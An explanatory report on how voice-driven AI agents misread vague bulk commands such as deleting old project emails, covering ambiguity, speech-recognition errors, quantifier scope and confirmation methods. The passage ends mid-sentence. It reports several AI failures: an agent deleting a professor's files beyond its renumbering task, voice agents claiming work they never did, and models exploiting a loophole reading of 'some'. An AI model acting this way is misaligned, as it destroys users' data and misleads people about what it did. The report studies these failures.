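# How AI agents should handle vague spoken commands that affect many items

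## What a spoken bulk command leaves open

A bulk command, such as "archive all the receipts", is an instruction to apply one operation to every item that fits a description. More and more people now speak such commands to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act through other software. An agent with access to a mailbox, for example, can search for, file and delete messages. The user usually has a more exact set of items in mind than the spoken description conveys.

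Talking to a mailbox became fairly ordinary in 2026. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google brought Gmail Live, a voice interface to the inbox, to personal accounts in September and began extending it to workplace accounts in October. Mehta describes a tool for finding information, such as a detail buried across several email threads. Other products also let the user change the mailbox. Microsoft's support page for Copilot, the assistant in the Outlook mail program, lists archiving and deleting among the available actions and gives "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today" as something a user can type or say. Voice works in the phone versions of Outlook. A preview feature, described in Microsoft's *Catch up on your Inbox with Copilot voice in Outlook*, lets users go through their inbox by voice while they look at something else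 and delete messages as they go.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a user says to an agent, "Delete all the old emails from the Henderson project." The mailbox has a Henderson folder, an Anderson folder, and many messages elsewhere that mention Henderson. The command has at least four readings, meaning interpretations exact enough for the agent to carry out. The items that a reading would change are its affected set.

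| Reading | What the user wants gone | Affected set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old messages in the Henderson folder | 180 |
| B | Everything in the Henderson folder | 420 |
| C | Old messages anywhere that mention Henderson | 640 |
| D | The Anderson folder; the name came through wrongly | 95 |

All of these are plausible. A is probably what a stranger would guess. B is what someone would mean if they considered the whole project finished and therefore all its mail old. C suits someone who rarely files anything, and D requires only one transcription error.

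Every message in A is also in B and C, and B and C share no other messages. So B adds 240 messages to A, C adds a different 460, and the three readings together cover 880. The 180 messages in A are core items, meaning they are in the affected set of every reading under consideration. The other 700 are contested, meaning only some of the readings include them.

If D is included, the core is empty and all 975 messages are contested, because the Anderson folder shares no messages with the other three sets. Whether an item counts as core therefore depends on which readings are on the list. An agent that leaves D off will treat 180 messages as safe to delete, and if the user said "Anderson", it will be wrong about all of them.

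A command like this is underspecified, meaning that its words and context fit more than one set of items or more than one operation. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, which it attributes to the language itself, when words or constructions have several meanings. Underspecification also depends on the context. If the user had just asked to see the Henderson folder sorted by date, and then said "delete all the old emails" while looking at it, much the same words might have left little doubt about what the user meant.

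The distinction bears on what kind of mistake an agent makes. She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent instead sends that person $30, which anyone can see is wrong by comparing the action with the request. They treat separately the agent that picks one of several plausible interpretations and acts on it without asking. If the Henderson agent deletes the 640 messages of C, its action fits the user's words. Comparing the two would not reveal the mistake, which was to treat the sentence as if it had only one meaning.

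### Five places where the command is open

The four readings come apart at different points, and information that settles one point can leave the rest exactly as they were.

The first uncertainty is whether the transcript has the right words. Speech recognition (ASR) converts sound into text, and an agent that works from the transcript has no other record of what the user said. Many Americans pronounce "call Erin" and "call Aaron" the same way. Reading D comes from a transcription error of this kind. If the name were garbled, the search would return nothing and the agent would say so, but this mailbox has a real Henderson folder, so the search succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

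The word "all" also leaves open which items are included. It is a quantifier, a word or phrase for how many items the speaker means, like "most", "every" or "a few". Quantifiers nearly always cover less than they seem to. Someone who asks a flatmate to wash all the dishes means the ones in the sink, not the clean ones in the cupboard. Linguists call this unspoken limit domain restriction. In the Henderson command, the limit might be one folder or the entire mailbox, which is most of the difference between A and C. It might also exclude sent mail or starred messages.

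"Old" is vague in a more familiar way. It specifies no date, just as "Move the big files to the other drive" specifies no number of megabytes. The 180 messages of A depend on a cut-off, and a different cut-off would give a different count. "Old" also leaves open what to measure. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995), a survey of programs that turn ordinary sentences into database queries or updates (NLIDBs), points out that a "large company" may be one with high sales or one with many employees. An email can likewise be old because its sender wrote it long ago or because its conversation has gone quiet. One system in the survey, LDC-1, required the person who installed it to define every permissible pairing of adjective and noun in advance, which nobody does for a private mailbox.

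The parts of the sentence can also combine in more than one way. In "delete the photos and videos from March", "from March" may apply to both or only to the videos. In the Henderson command, "from the Henderson project" can modify "emails", meaning messages that came out of the project, wherever they are now, or "delete", meaning messages to be removed from the place with that name. "Old" can pick out some of the messages, as in A, or describe all of them, as in B. Someone who says "get that old junk out of the garage" does not want the newer junk left behind. Scope, the part of a sentence that a quantifier or a negation governs, can also be ambiguous. "Don't delete all the drafts" may mean that every draft must be kept or only that at least one must be.

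Androutsopoulos and colleagues give the example "List all employees in the division making shoes", where grammar cannot settle whether the employees or the division makes the shoes. They describe two remedies. The program can paraphrase both readings and have the user choose, or it can print both answers and label them. Printing both is harmless for a question, since the user reads one list and ignores the other, but the same approach does not work for deletion. An agent that carried out all of A, B and C would delete 880 messages. They also assumed that users type their requests, so all the difficulties they describe would remain even with a perfect transcript.

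The last thing a command can leave open is the operation. "Clear my Friday" may mean cancelling the meetings or moving them to another day. She and her colleagues use the case of a user who tells an agent to "handle" some requests. The agent pays the user's overdue tickets, though rejecting the requests or merely reporting them would have fitted the word equally well. "Delete" sounds more definite, but in email it can mean two things. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, a user can move a deleted message back out of the trash for 30 days but cannot recover a permanently deleted one. In Google's *Method*, a reference page for people who write software that works with Gmail, the "delete" operation erases a message immediately and permanently, and Google recommends the "trash" operation instead. An agent that matches the user's verb to the operation of the same name therefore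 picks the irreversible one. Because "delete" has these two meanings, the four Henderson readings become eight.

### Why people give bulk commands in words

Selecting messages on a screen avoids all of these problems, because the affected set is the items the user ticks. This raises the question of why anyone who could select messages would describe them instead.

Selecting items one by one is slow, and for many sets it is impractical. Androutsopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with Shoptalk, a prototype from the research institute SRI for running a factory, which accepted typed language and mouse clicks together. To move goods between stations, a user filled in a form. The user could type "each baked lot" in the field for which lots to move. With only a mouse, the user would have had to select every baked lot from a display of them all. The next field could hold "the manual inspection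 station with the smallest queue", which is short in English but would otherwise take a formal query or a string of nested menus. In *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface*, a paper on the ideas behind Shoptalk, Cohen (1992) argues more generally that pointing is little help with large sets or with objects that are not on the screen, and that language works well for both.

Buxton (1993), in *HCI and the Inadequacies of Direct Manipulation Systems*, distinguished between specifying what a command acts on by demonstration and by description. A circuit designer who wants to replace one And gate and the inverter after it with a single Nand gate can click on the two parts. To replace every such pair in a large circuit, the designer needs to state a condition, and the graphical programs of the day had no good way to enter one. Gentner and Nielsen (1995), in *The Anti-Mac*, added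 that language can group a complicated set of objects under a single name, as "the Henderson project" does. They also saw natural language's ability to handle ambiguity and fuzzy categories as a merit.

Describing items instead of selecting them has its merits, but it leaves the machine to decide which ones fit. Someone who selects 180 messages by hand has seen each of them on the screen, at least briefly, while someone who describes them has seen none. Shoptalk's form left the machine a little less to decide. Its separate fields for object and destination kept "the block in the box" and "on the table in the corner" from running together into the wrong phrase, but a person talking to a phone has no such fields.

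### Why the number of items matters

An agent that misreads "delete this email" deletes one wrong email, probably one that the user has just been looking at. With a bulk command, an agent that chooses the wrong reading applies it to every item in the set. If the user meant A and the agent carries out C, it deletes 460 messages that the user wanted to keep. Each of those deletions is an overstep, an action on an item the user did not mean or one broader than the user meant. If the user meant B and the agent carries out C, it deletes the same 460 and leaves behind 240 messages that should have gone. The user may have no chance to interrupt, because Google lets a program change the labels on up to 1,000 messages in a single request, so all 880 would fit into one.

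The user also can't easily notice the mistake, because a phone shows only a few messages at a time and a spoken "done" shows none. Someone deleting by hand in Gmail on a computer at least sees how many conversations are selected before deleting them. The user may discover that the 460 messages are gone only when looking for one of them, possibly after the 30 days in the trash have run out.

The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the items can be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, a file-storage service.

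*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for running computer systems and found that they barely grew more careful as the stakes rose. Unclear targets were the main source of wrong or over-broad actions. Vague wording about what to do was less harmful, as long as there was only one thing the agent could do it to. The test did not involve spoken commands about email, but if the pattern holds for mailboxes, the phrase "all the old emails from the Henderson project" is more dangerous than the word "delete" in the Henderson command.

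An agent that recognises a command as underspecified has three broad options besides guessing. It can ask the user a question whose answer rules out some of the readings. It can act conservatively, for instance by moving only the 180 core messages to the trash and leaving the other 700 alone. Or it can preview what the command would change before changing anything. Gmail's assistant offers a simple preview, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail getting personalized smart replies as Google Vids adds AI avatars* (2025). When asked to delete all the unread emails from one sender from last year, it gives the number of messages, lets the user look at them, and waits for a tap before deleting them.

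## How speech recognition errors change a command

A spoken command usually changes a mailbox in three steps. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript. A language model turns the transcript into a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives the values it needs (its arguments). The mail program then carries out the call. For reading A of the Henderson command, the call might name the operation "move to trash" and give two arguments, the folder "Henderson" and a cut-off date. The mail program receives only the call, so it cannot detect that the folder name came from a misheard word.

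Only some recognition errors change what the agent does. If the recogniser writes "that Henderson project" for "the Henderson project", the language model will almost certainly produce the same call. But if it writes "Henderson" when the user said "Anderson", the model will produce an equally well-formed call that deletes the wrong messages.

Some newer systems use speech-to-speech models, which process audio directly without a separate recogniser and can issue tool calls. These models can also misrecognise words, and it may then be harder to find where the mistake happened.

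### Why word error rate is a poor guide to harm

Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. This measure counts every word equally. The Henderson command has nine words, so any single mistake gives an error rate of 11%. The examples below show four such mistakes, for an agent that would choose reading A if it heard the command correctly.

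| The user said | The recogniser wrote | Error rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "...from the Henderson project" | "...from that Henderson project" | 11% | The right 180 messages go |
| "Delete all the old emails..." | "Delete all the emails..." | 11% | 420 go, 240 too many |
| "...the Anderson project" | "...the Henderson project" | 11% | 180 wrong messages go and the Anderson mail stays |
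| "Don't delete the old emails..." | "Delete the old emails..." | 11% | 180 go that the user wanted to keep |

Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Talk2Agent* that word error rate only loosely tracks task success. They gave one agent the same command-line tasks in ten ways, two typed and eight through some combination of speech recogniser and correction step. The correlation between word accuracy and task success was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.47. It takes the requirements that the task's grader checks and estimates how much of the grade the agent could still earn from those that survive in the transcript.

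Two recognisers with the same error rate can also differ in how accurately they transcribe important words. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 recordings of people speaking at work. The recordings contain 1,482 marked values, such as file paths, dates and phone numbers. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet, two widely used recognisers, both got about 10% of the words wrong, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the marked values and Parakeet 78.81%.

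### Changing one word at a time

These comparisons don't show which word errors change what a command does. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) built a test for this, SpeechEvalX, in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* In their example, "Set the temperature to 22," changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" are both one-word substitutions, but only the second changes what the thermostat does.

One study took 210 spoken requests and made a set of altered transcripts for each, changing a different kind of word in each transcript with a single edit. The request, the number of edits and the type of edit stayed the same across the comparison, so any difference in outcome had to come from which word had changed. The study then tested whether a language model produced the right tool call from the original and altered transcripts. The right call was always the one that matched the original request, since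 a recognition error does not change what the user wants.

Separately, they ran 594 requests through three real recognisers and counted how often each kind of error preceded a wrong action. The table gives both results.

| Kind of word | Drop in correct actions after one edit (percentage points) | Real errors followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 25.7 | 20 of 42 |
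| Number, date or time | 21.9 | 35 of 104 |
| Name | 17.1 | 37 of 128 |
| Word that selects the operation | 12.4 | 23 of 87 |
| Other value the tool needs | 9.5 | 29 of 159 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 19 of 201 |
| Other harmless word | 1.4 | 17 of 236 |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, which is some evidence that the artificial edits resemble real errors. The right-hand column is weaker evidence about any one kind of word, because a real transcript may contain several errors and Wang and colleagues count it under each of them. Errors in negation were the least common but the most likely to lead to a wrong action.

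Even in the worst category, negation, most edits did no damage. Changing a negation turned 58 right actions into wrong ones and 4 wrong ones into right ones, and left the outcome of the other 148 requests unchanged. Across all seven kinds of word, the edits made 216 right actions wrong. In 103 of those, the model called the right tool in the right format but supplied a wrong value. Such a call can delete the wrong folder without producing the error message that a malformed call would.

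SpeechEvalX is a limited guide to bulk commands. It tested two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants in late 2026. The speech was synthetic and in English, and each request needed at most one tool call, while a bulk deletion often takes a search followed by an action on the results. A stronger model would probably correct more recognition errors, for instance by noticing that a sentence no longer makes sense. It would have fewer clues that "22" had been misheard as "32", because someone might want either temperature.

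### Numbers, exceptions and names in bulk commands

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. The assistant hears "fifty", and the package goes to the wrong house. In a bulk command, the same error changes how many items are affected. If the assistant hears "Delete the last fifteen messages" as "Delete the last fifty messages", it deletes 35 messages that the user meant to keep.

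Whether a misheard number makes a command affect too many items or too few depends on how the command uses the number. If the user says "delete everything older than fifteen months" and the agent hears "fifty months", it deletes too little, and the user can ask again. If the user says "older than fifty days" and the agent hears "fifteen days", it deletes five extra weeks of mail. Always assuming the smaller number is therefore not a safe rule for an agent.

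Losing a negation reverses a command, which is worse than making it affect too many items. If the microphone opens a moment late, it cuts off the first word of "Don't delete the Henderson emails," and what remains is a valid command to delete them. If the agent hears "delete the unread ones" as "delete the read ones," it deletes everything the user wanted to keep. In a folder of 420 messages with 30 unread, it would wrongly delete 390 and leave the 30 unread ones.

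If a speech recogniser drops only "except" from "Delete everything in the folder except the contracts", the command becomes nonsense, and a capable model might stop and ask. But if the recording ends after "folder", the exception is lost and nothing in the remaining sentence shows that there was one. Recognisers can also produce words that nobody spoke when parts of a recording are cut off, as they did in WildASR, a test that Ivry and colleagues cite.

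A misheard name is most dangerous when it matches a real folder. In reading D, for example, the agent deletes 180 messages the user never mentioned and keeps all 95 that the user wanted to delete.

### How voice agents do on whole tasks

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on how often an agent goes wrong over a whole conversation, where the agent can ask questions and the user can object. Changing single words cannot show this. The test has 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight. A simulated caller brings each task to a voice agent, and both can speak at the same time. The agent passes only if it gives the caller the right information and the company's database ends up in the correct state.

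The language model GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time on a typed version of the tasks. Three commercial voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026 succeeded 31% to 51% of the time with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% of the time with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Mishearing accounts for only part of this gap. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls, on tasks that text models or voice agents in easier conditions could do, and identified the first critical error in each. The agent misheard the caller in 26 calls, and heard correctly but reasoned badly in 29. The most common obstacle was identifying the caller, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Some agents also reported work they had not done. One told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it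 had made no tool call.

Those scores are already out of date. In *𝜏-voice*, Sierra, the company that employs most of the test's developers, reports that the best voice result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the same test and gets lower scores. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the firm gave 52.1% to the model Sierra puts at 67%, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Riley (2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...* that, in the firm's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra doing the reasoning, had reached 74.5% by October, and Grok Voice 3.0 had reached 71.6%.

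Other results suggest that errors from a good recogniser now reduce an agent's performance only slightly on average. When Chiba and colleagues used Google's Gemini to transcribe synthetic speech, their agent completed 40.8% of command-line tasks, the same percentage as with typed text. With Parakeet as the recogniser, it completed 24.2%. On desktop tasks with recordings of real people, an agent that received the audio directly scored 58.9%, against 61.8% for text. Ivry and colleagues also describe an experiment in which added noise affected tool calls only modestly.

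Averages like these understate the risk of bulk commands because they count each failed task once, whether the agent damaged one record or several hundred. A recogniser that transcribes almost everything correctly but turns "Anderson" into "Henderson" once a month would score very well and still cause someone to lose a folder.

Most tests of voice agents don't check what the agent changed. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) surveyed work published up to October 2026 and found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked the state of an outside system or a record of the actions performed. Of the 21 evaluations of task completion, only 5 used real human speech. In one published report that the survey audited, the agent scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool, but only 33.0% of its calls were exactly right. For "delete all the old emails from the Henderson project",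 the right tool is easy to choose, and an agent that used it on the wrong folder would still score well for tool choice.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a transcript with every word right omits stress and tone, which can change what a command means. In the Henderson command, a user who stresses "old", as in "delete all the *old* emails", is probably contrasting them with newer ones that should stay, which favours reading A over reading B. A user who says "all the old emails" wearily, without a pause, may mean the whole lot.

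Pauses also group words. In "delete the photos, and videos from March", a pause after "photos" suggests that the date applies only to the videos. In "don't delete all the drafts", heavy stress on "all" and a rising pitch at the end tend to mean that some drafts can be deleted. Pitch can also show whether the user is giving a command. "Delete the Henderson emails?" may be a user thinking aloud, but if the recogniser leaves out the question mark, the transcript reads as a command.

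None of these cues is reliable. People stress words for various reasons, and many speakers don't use intonation to clarify a scope ambiguity because they haven't noticed it. An agent should treat intonation as evidence that makes one reading more likely. If it heard a stressed "old", it would still have to guess the cut-off date.

*Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists the loss of intonation and overlapping speech among the drawbacks of reducing speech to text. A model that works from the audio can keep these cues, though Xu and colleagues note that its decisions become harder to inspect. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* recommends that testers evaluate the recording itself, noting that a transcript can look complete and still miss what happened.

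Models that can hear the audio do not always use it well. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test built around realistic speech, found that models performed unevenly on tasks that depend on how someone speaks rather than which words they use. In *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), systems that transcribed speech and then reasoned over the text beat models that worked directly from the audio, although the best of these systems averaged only 60.6% at filling in the details of English tool calls. The high scores of late 2026 show that models working from audio have improved a great deal since then, but not that they attend to which words a speaker stresses, because an agent can pass a customer-service task by getting the words right.

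### Corrections and other people's voices

When a speaker changes their mind halfway through a sentence, a transcript can obscure the correction. A listener can easily follow "Delete all, no, archive all the Henderson emails". Without commas, it becomes "delete all no archive all the Henderson emails", which could be read as an instruction to delete the emails and keep no archive. A recogniser that removes hesitations may also drop the "no", leaving two commands in a row.

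An agent can also act before the user has finished correcting a command. If the user pauses after "delete all the Henderson emails" and then adds "no, archive them", an agent that started at the pause has already acted, and understanding the correction afterwards doesn't undo that. Ivry and colleagues give the example of "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and cite the benchmark Full-Duplex-Bench v3, in which an early tool call can keep an outdated destination after the speaker has corrected it. The benchmark plays agents 100 recordings of real people who hesitate and stumble as they make requests, according to *Jarvis* (2026), which used it to test a voice agent.

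Xu and colleagues separate two questions that an agent can easily confuse: whether the user has stopped talking, and whether the agent knows enough to let an action depend on what it has heard. They call the point at which it knows enough the commitment boundary. An agent can reasonably answer "what's in the Henderson folder?" as soon as the user stops talking, since a wrong answer wastes a few seconds. Before a bulk deletion, it can listen for another second or two with almost no inconvenience to the user.

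Interrupting may not help either. Negi and colleagues point out that an agent can stop speaking while its task continues in the background. A user who shouts "no, stop!" during a deletion and hears the agent fall silent will naturally assume that the deletion has stopped too. None of the three published reports they audited included a measurement of the task's state after an interruption.

The agent may also respond to sounds or speech not meant for it. In τ-Voice, simulated callers sometimes coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" or said "hold on" to someone else. OpenAI's agent correctly ignored these only 6% of the time, and the agents from Google and xAI a little over half the time. In a customer-service call, this mostly makes the conversation awkward. But Ivry and colleagues describe experiments in which voice assistants mistook another speaker's interjection for a correction by the user. If the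 user says "delete the old ones" and someone across the room says "no, all of them" about something else, an agent can recognise every word correctly and still delete the whole folder.

Telling voices apart would solve only part of this, because the agent would still need to know whose instructions count. A colleague standing at the user's desk may or may not have authority over the user's mail. Of the 26 benchmarks with several speakers in the survey by Negi and colleagues, only 2 checked what the agent had changed.

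### Whose commands agents mishear

The risk of a misheard command varies between speakers. When Ray and colleagues added varied accents to otherwise clean calls about retail orders, the share of tasks completed fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, and from 45% to 44% for Google's. Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only, because a speech synthesiser produced the accents. All three agents now have successors, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, the difference between products suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

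Error rates also vary widely with the speaker's age. In DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, a recogniser trained specifically on children's speech had a word error rate of 31% for children aged three and four, about 10% for those aged eight to eleven, and 5% from the age of twelve. OpenAI's general-purpose Whisper did worse in every age group.

Tests that use clear speech in familiar accents tend to hide such differences. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found that real accents, emotion and noise exposed recognition failures that the established clean-speech tests had missed. Public comparisons are slowly including more varieties of speech. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced the addition of two to a widely used ranking of recognisers, in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

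A fixed rule about when to trust the transcript of a bulk command will protect some users better than others. A check on every name may be tiresome for users whose speech the recogniser transcribes accurately, and will probably be just as tiresome for those whose accents it handles badly, even though they may need it several times a day.

### Checking what the agent heard

Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking travel, had recognisers far worse than today's, so they developed several ways to catch mistakes before the system acted on them.

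One method uses confidence scores, which estimate how likely each word is to be right. The system accepts a word that scores above an upper threshold, asks the user to repeat a word that scores below a lower one, and checks anything in between. The SpeechEvalX results suggest using stricter thresholds for numbers, names and negations than for words like "the", and a bulk deletion is a good reason to raise them further. How likely a mishearing must be to justify a question depends on how much harm the mistake would do, which a single word's score doesn't measure.

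Confidence scores can fail to reveal a dropped word, which matters a good deal for bulk commands. If a user says "Don't delete the Henderson emails" and the recogniser drops "don't", the transcript contains no low-scoring word to signal the error. The remaining four words may all score high because the recogniser transcribed them correctly.

Another remedy is to keep several candidate transcripts instead of only the best one. Xu and colleagues describe older systems that did this with word confusion networks, which record the alternatives for each position in the sentence. For the Henderson command, the network might hold "Henderson" at 70% and "Anderson" at 25%. The agent can then check these names against the mailbox. If there were no Anderson folder, that candidate would become much less likely. In this mailbox both folders exist, so reading D remains possible and the agent has a reason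 to ask the user. With a single transcript, reading D would be lost before the language model received the command.

An agent that receives only text can do a crude version of this by checking whether any other folder name sounds like the one in the transcript. This check takes little computation and would catch a mix-up between Henderson and Anderson.

Developers can also give the recogniser a list of likely words in advance, such as the names of the user's folders, or have a language model correct the transcript afterwards. Chiba and colleagues tested both. The word lists brought no consistent benefit. With Parakeet, correction raised completion from 40.6% to 52.5% on 15 tasks chosen because the agent's workspace held many relevant terms, but it made practically no difference across all 50 tasks in that comparison. Both methods are best suited to fixing a name that matches nothing, such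 as "Hendon's son" for "Henderson". When the wrong name is also a real folder, nothing in the transcript shows that it needs correcting.

The agent can also ask for explicit confirmation by repeating what it heard as a question, such as "Delete the Henderson mail, yes?", and waiting for an answer. Because the question includes both the name and the operation, the user has a chance to catch a wrong name or a lost "don't". This adds a turn to the conversation every time, even when the agent heard correctly. It also doesn't distinguish between readings A, B and C, since a user who meant any of them would say yes.

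Explicit confirmation is also less reliable when names sound alike. If the recogniser mistakes "Anderson" for "Henderson", a user listening to a phone in a noisy street may well hear "Anderson" in the confirmation and agree. The agent would do better to add a detail that does not depend on one syllable, such as "the Henderson folder, with 420 messages in it". Showing the name on a screen also works if the user is looking at it.

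An agent can mishear the user's answer to a clarifying question just as it can mishear the command, because both come through the same microphone. Ivry and colleagues warn that a test with noise only in the first request can miss failures that happen when the reply is noisy too. Repetition does not always help either, since callers in τ-Voice spelled their names without success. A "yes" is short and easy to recognise, but somebody else in the room can easily say it. Models also do not reliably ask for clarification. Ivry and colleagues cite a test called *Pardon?*, in which models that could answer spoken questions failed to request clarification when essential information was missing.

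Implicit confirmation avoids the extra turn. The agent repeats the value while moving on to the next step: "OK, the Henderson folder. How far back should I go?" A user who said "Anderson" can object instead of answering the question. This suits a conversation that collects details one at a time, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet and the user is about to speak anyway. But the user has to notice the wrong name and interrupt, which is hard to do while driving.

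Implicit confirmation does not suit an action that runs at once. If the agent says "Deleting the old Henderson emails" as it sends the request, the mail program may finish before the user hears the name. Since one request can cover up to 1,000 messages, there may be no way to stop partway through. The sentence then only tells the user what is already happening. The agent can still confirm the folder and the date implicitly, as long as it asks an explicit question before deleting anything.

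Ivry and colleagues propose a similarly strict scoring method. If an agent places a wrong order, hears the user's correction, cancels the order and places the right one, it has reached the goal but does not count as having succeeded, because the task's rules prohibited the wrong order.

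## How quantifiers and scope pick out a set of items

Suppose the recogniser correctly transcribes the command "Delete all the old emails from the Henderson project." That rules out reading D, but A, B and C remain possible because English leaves several decisions to the listener. Linguists and the builders of early database programs studied most of these decisions decades ago, and their notation lets us state exactly what each reading would delete.

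### A quantifier relates two sets

In the theory of generalized quantifiers, which Barwise and Cooper brought into linguistics in 1981, a word such as "all" expresses a relation between two sets. "All the drafts are gone" is true if the set of drafts is contained in the set of things that are gone. Speelman and Adriaens, in *A Dutch to SQL database interface using Generalized Quantifier Theory*, used this idea in a program that turned Dutch questions into SQL, the standard database query language. The table adapts their definitions to deletion. S is the set of items the user describes, T is the set of items the agent deletes, and # means "the number of items in".

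| Word | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| all | S \ T = ∅ | Nothing in S is left over |
| exactly three | #(S ∩ T) = 3 | Three items in S go |
| more than half | #(S ∩ T) > #S / 2 | Over half of S goes |
| both | S \ T = ∅, if #S = 2 | As "all", but undefined unless S has two items |

Ordinary logic has only two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Speelman and Adriaens repeat two of Barwise and Cooper's objections to relying on them. "Exactly three" needs a long, clumsy formula, and "more than half" can't be written. Programmers who have only these two symbols are also tempted to translate roughly. One earlier program translated both "some" and "the" as "there is". An agent that did this with "delete the draft" could delete any one of the user's drafts.

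"Both" is defined only for a set of exactly two items, so an agent can use it to check whether it has found the right set. If a user says "delete both backups" and the agent finds five, that suggests it is looking at the wrong set.

These definitions specify when a statement is true, but an agent given a command has to make the statement true. The condition for "all" is too weak to guide this on its own, because an agent that emptied the whole mailbox would satisfy it by leaving no old Henderson email undeleted. The agent also has to assume, without being told, that nothing outside S should be deleted. With that assumption, "all", "every" and "both" determine the affected set completely once S is known.

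"Most", "some" and "ten" specify only the size of a set, not which items are in it. If the user says "delete most of them" and means the 180 messages of reading A, "most" means more than half, so at least 91. The number of ways to choose 91 messages out of 180 has 53 digits. The user presumably has a principle in mind, such as oldest first, but hasn't stated it.

### The unspoken limit on "all"

Domain restriction narrows the set S to items within an unspoken limit, so "all the emails" covers only the emails within that limit. Philosophers of language disagree about where the limit comes from. On one view, the sentence literally concerns every email in the world, and the listener works out that the speaker can't have meant that. Stanley and Szabó (2000), in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, argued instead that the limit is part of the sentence, as an unpronounced variable attached to the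 noun. One of their arguments is that the limit can change within a single sentence.

How an agent limits a phrase like "the newest file" can change how many items a bulk command deletes. Suppose someone with 12 project folders of 30 files each says, "In every project folder, delete everything except the newest file." If the agent limits "the newest file" to each folder in turn, it keeps 12 files. If it applies one limit to the whole sentence, such as "files in my project folders", it keeps only the single newest file and deletes the other 359.

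### Vague words and vague amounts

A vague adjective such as "old" has no natural cut-off, so the agent has to choose one that the user never specified. Someone who calls a 400-day-old email old is unlikely to deny that a 399-day-old one is old too, but repeating that step often enough would make yesterday's email old.

A stricter cut-off picks out a subset of the items that a looser one does. Suppose a drive has 300 files over 100 megabytes, 40 of them over a gigabyte, and the user says "delete the big files". If the cut-off lies between those two sizes, the 40 largest are core items and only the other 260 are contested. The subset relation no longer holds when it is unclear whether "big" refers to file size or, for example, video length, because a long video can be a small file.

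Vague amounts cause similar trouble. "Most" may technically mean more than half, but a user who asks an agent to delete most of their photos and finds 49% left will probably think it stopped early. "A few" has no agreed number. "Some" is literally true of a single item, but listeners normally expect more.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested how models act on vague quantities. They told each model to keep as many objects as it could, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". When they asked directly what the user wanted, all but the smallest models always answered "more than one". Llama-3.1-70B still gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Most of the other models gave away more, and all the models tested are now old. But the result shows that a model can understand a vague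 word correctly and still act on a different reading when another instruction favours it. For a mail agent, the other instruction might be a standing one to free up storage.

### Which quantifier comes first

When a sentence has two quantifiers, the listener has to decide which one depends on the other. Androutsopoulos and colleagues give the example "Has every student taken some course?" The speaker may want to know whether each student has taken at least one course, or whether there is one course they have all taken.

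The same thing happens in "Move every invoice to a new folder." In the formulas below, → means "if ... then" and ∧ means "and". If each invoice gets a folder, the command means:

∀i (invoice(i) → ∃f (new-folder(f) ∧ move(i, f)))

For every invoice i, there is a new folder f such that i goes into f. Because ∃f stands inside the scope of ∀i, the choice of folder can depend on the invoice. If all the invoices share a folder, the order is reversed:

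∃f (new-folder(f) ∧ ∀i (invoice(i) → move(i, f)))

Under this reading, all the invoices go into one new folder. With 60 invoices, the agent creates one folder under this reading and 60 under the other. It moves the same 60 invoices either way, so checking which invoices are affected would not reveal that the agent chose the wrong reading.

The shared-folder formula implies the other one, since if all the invoices go into one folder, each has a folder to go into. An agent that always used one folder would therefore satisfy both formulas, but it would not satisfy a user who wanted 60 separate folders, because the formula for separate folders allows them to differ without requiring it. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) has a comparable pair of readings for a team of robots. Either each rover can avoid some hazardous area, possibly a different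 one for each, or there is one area that all of them can avoid. Both readings allow the rovers to drive into the remaining hazardous areas.

In other commands, scope does change the affected set. "Delete the photos in every album" can tell the agent to go through the albums and delete what it finds:

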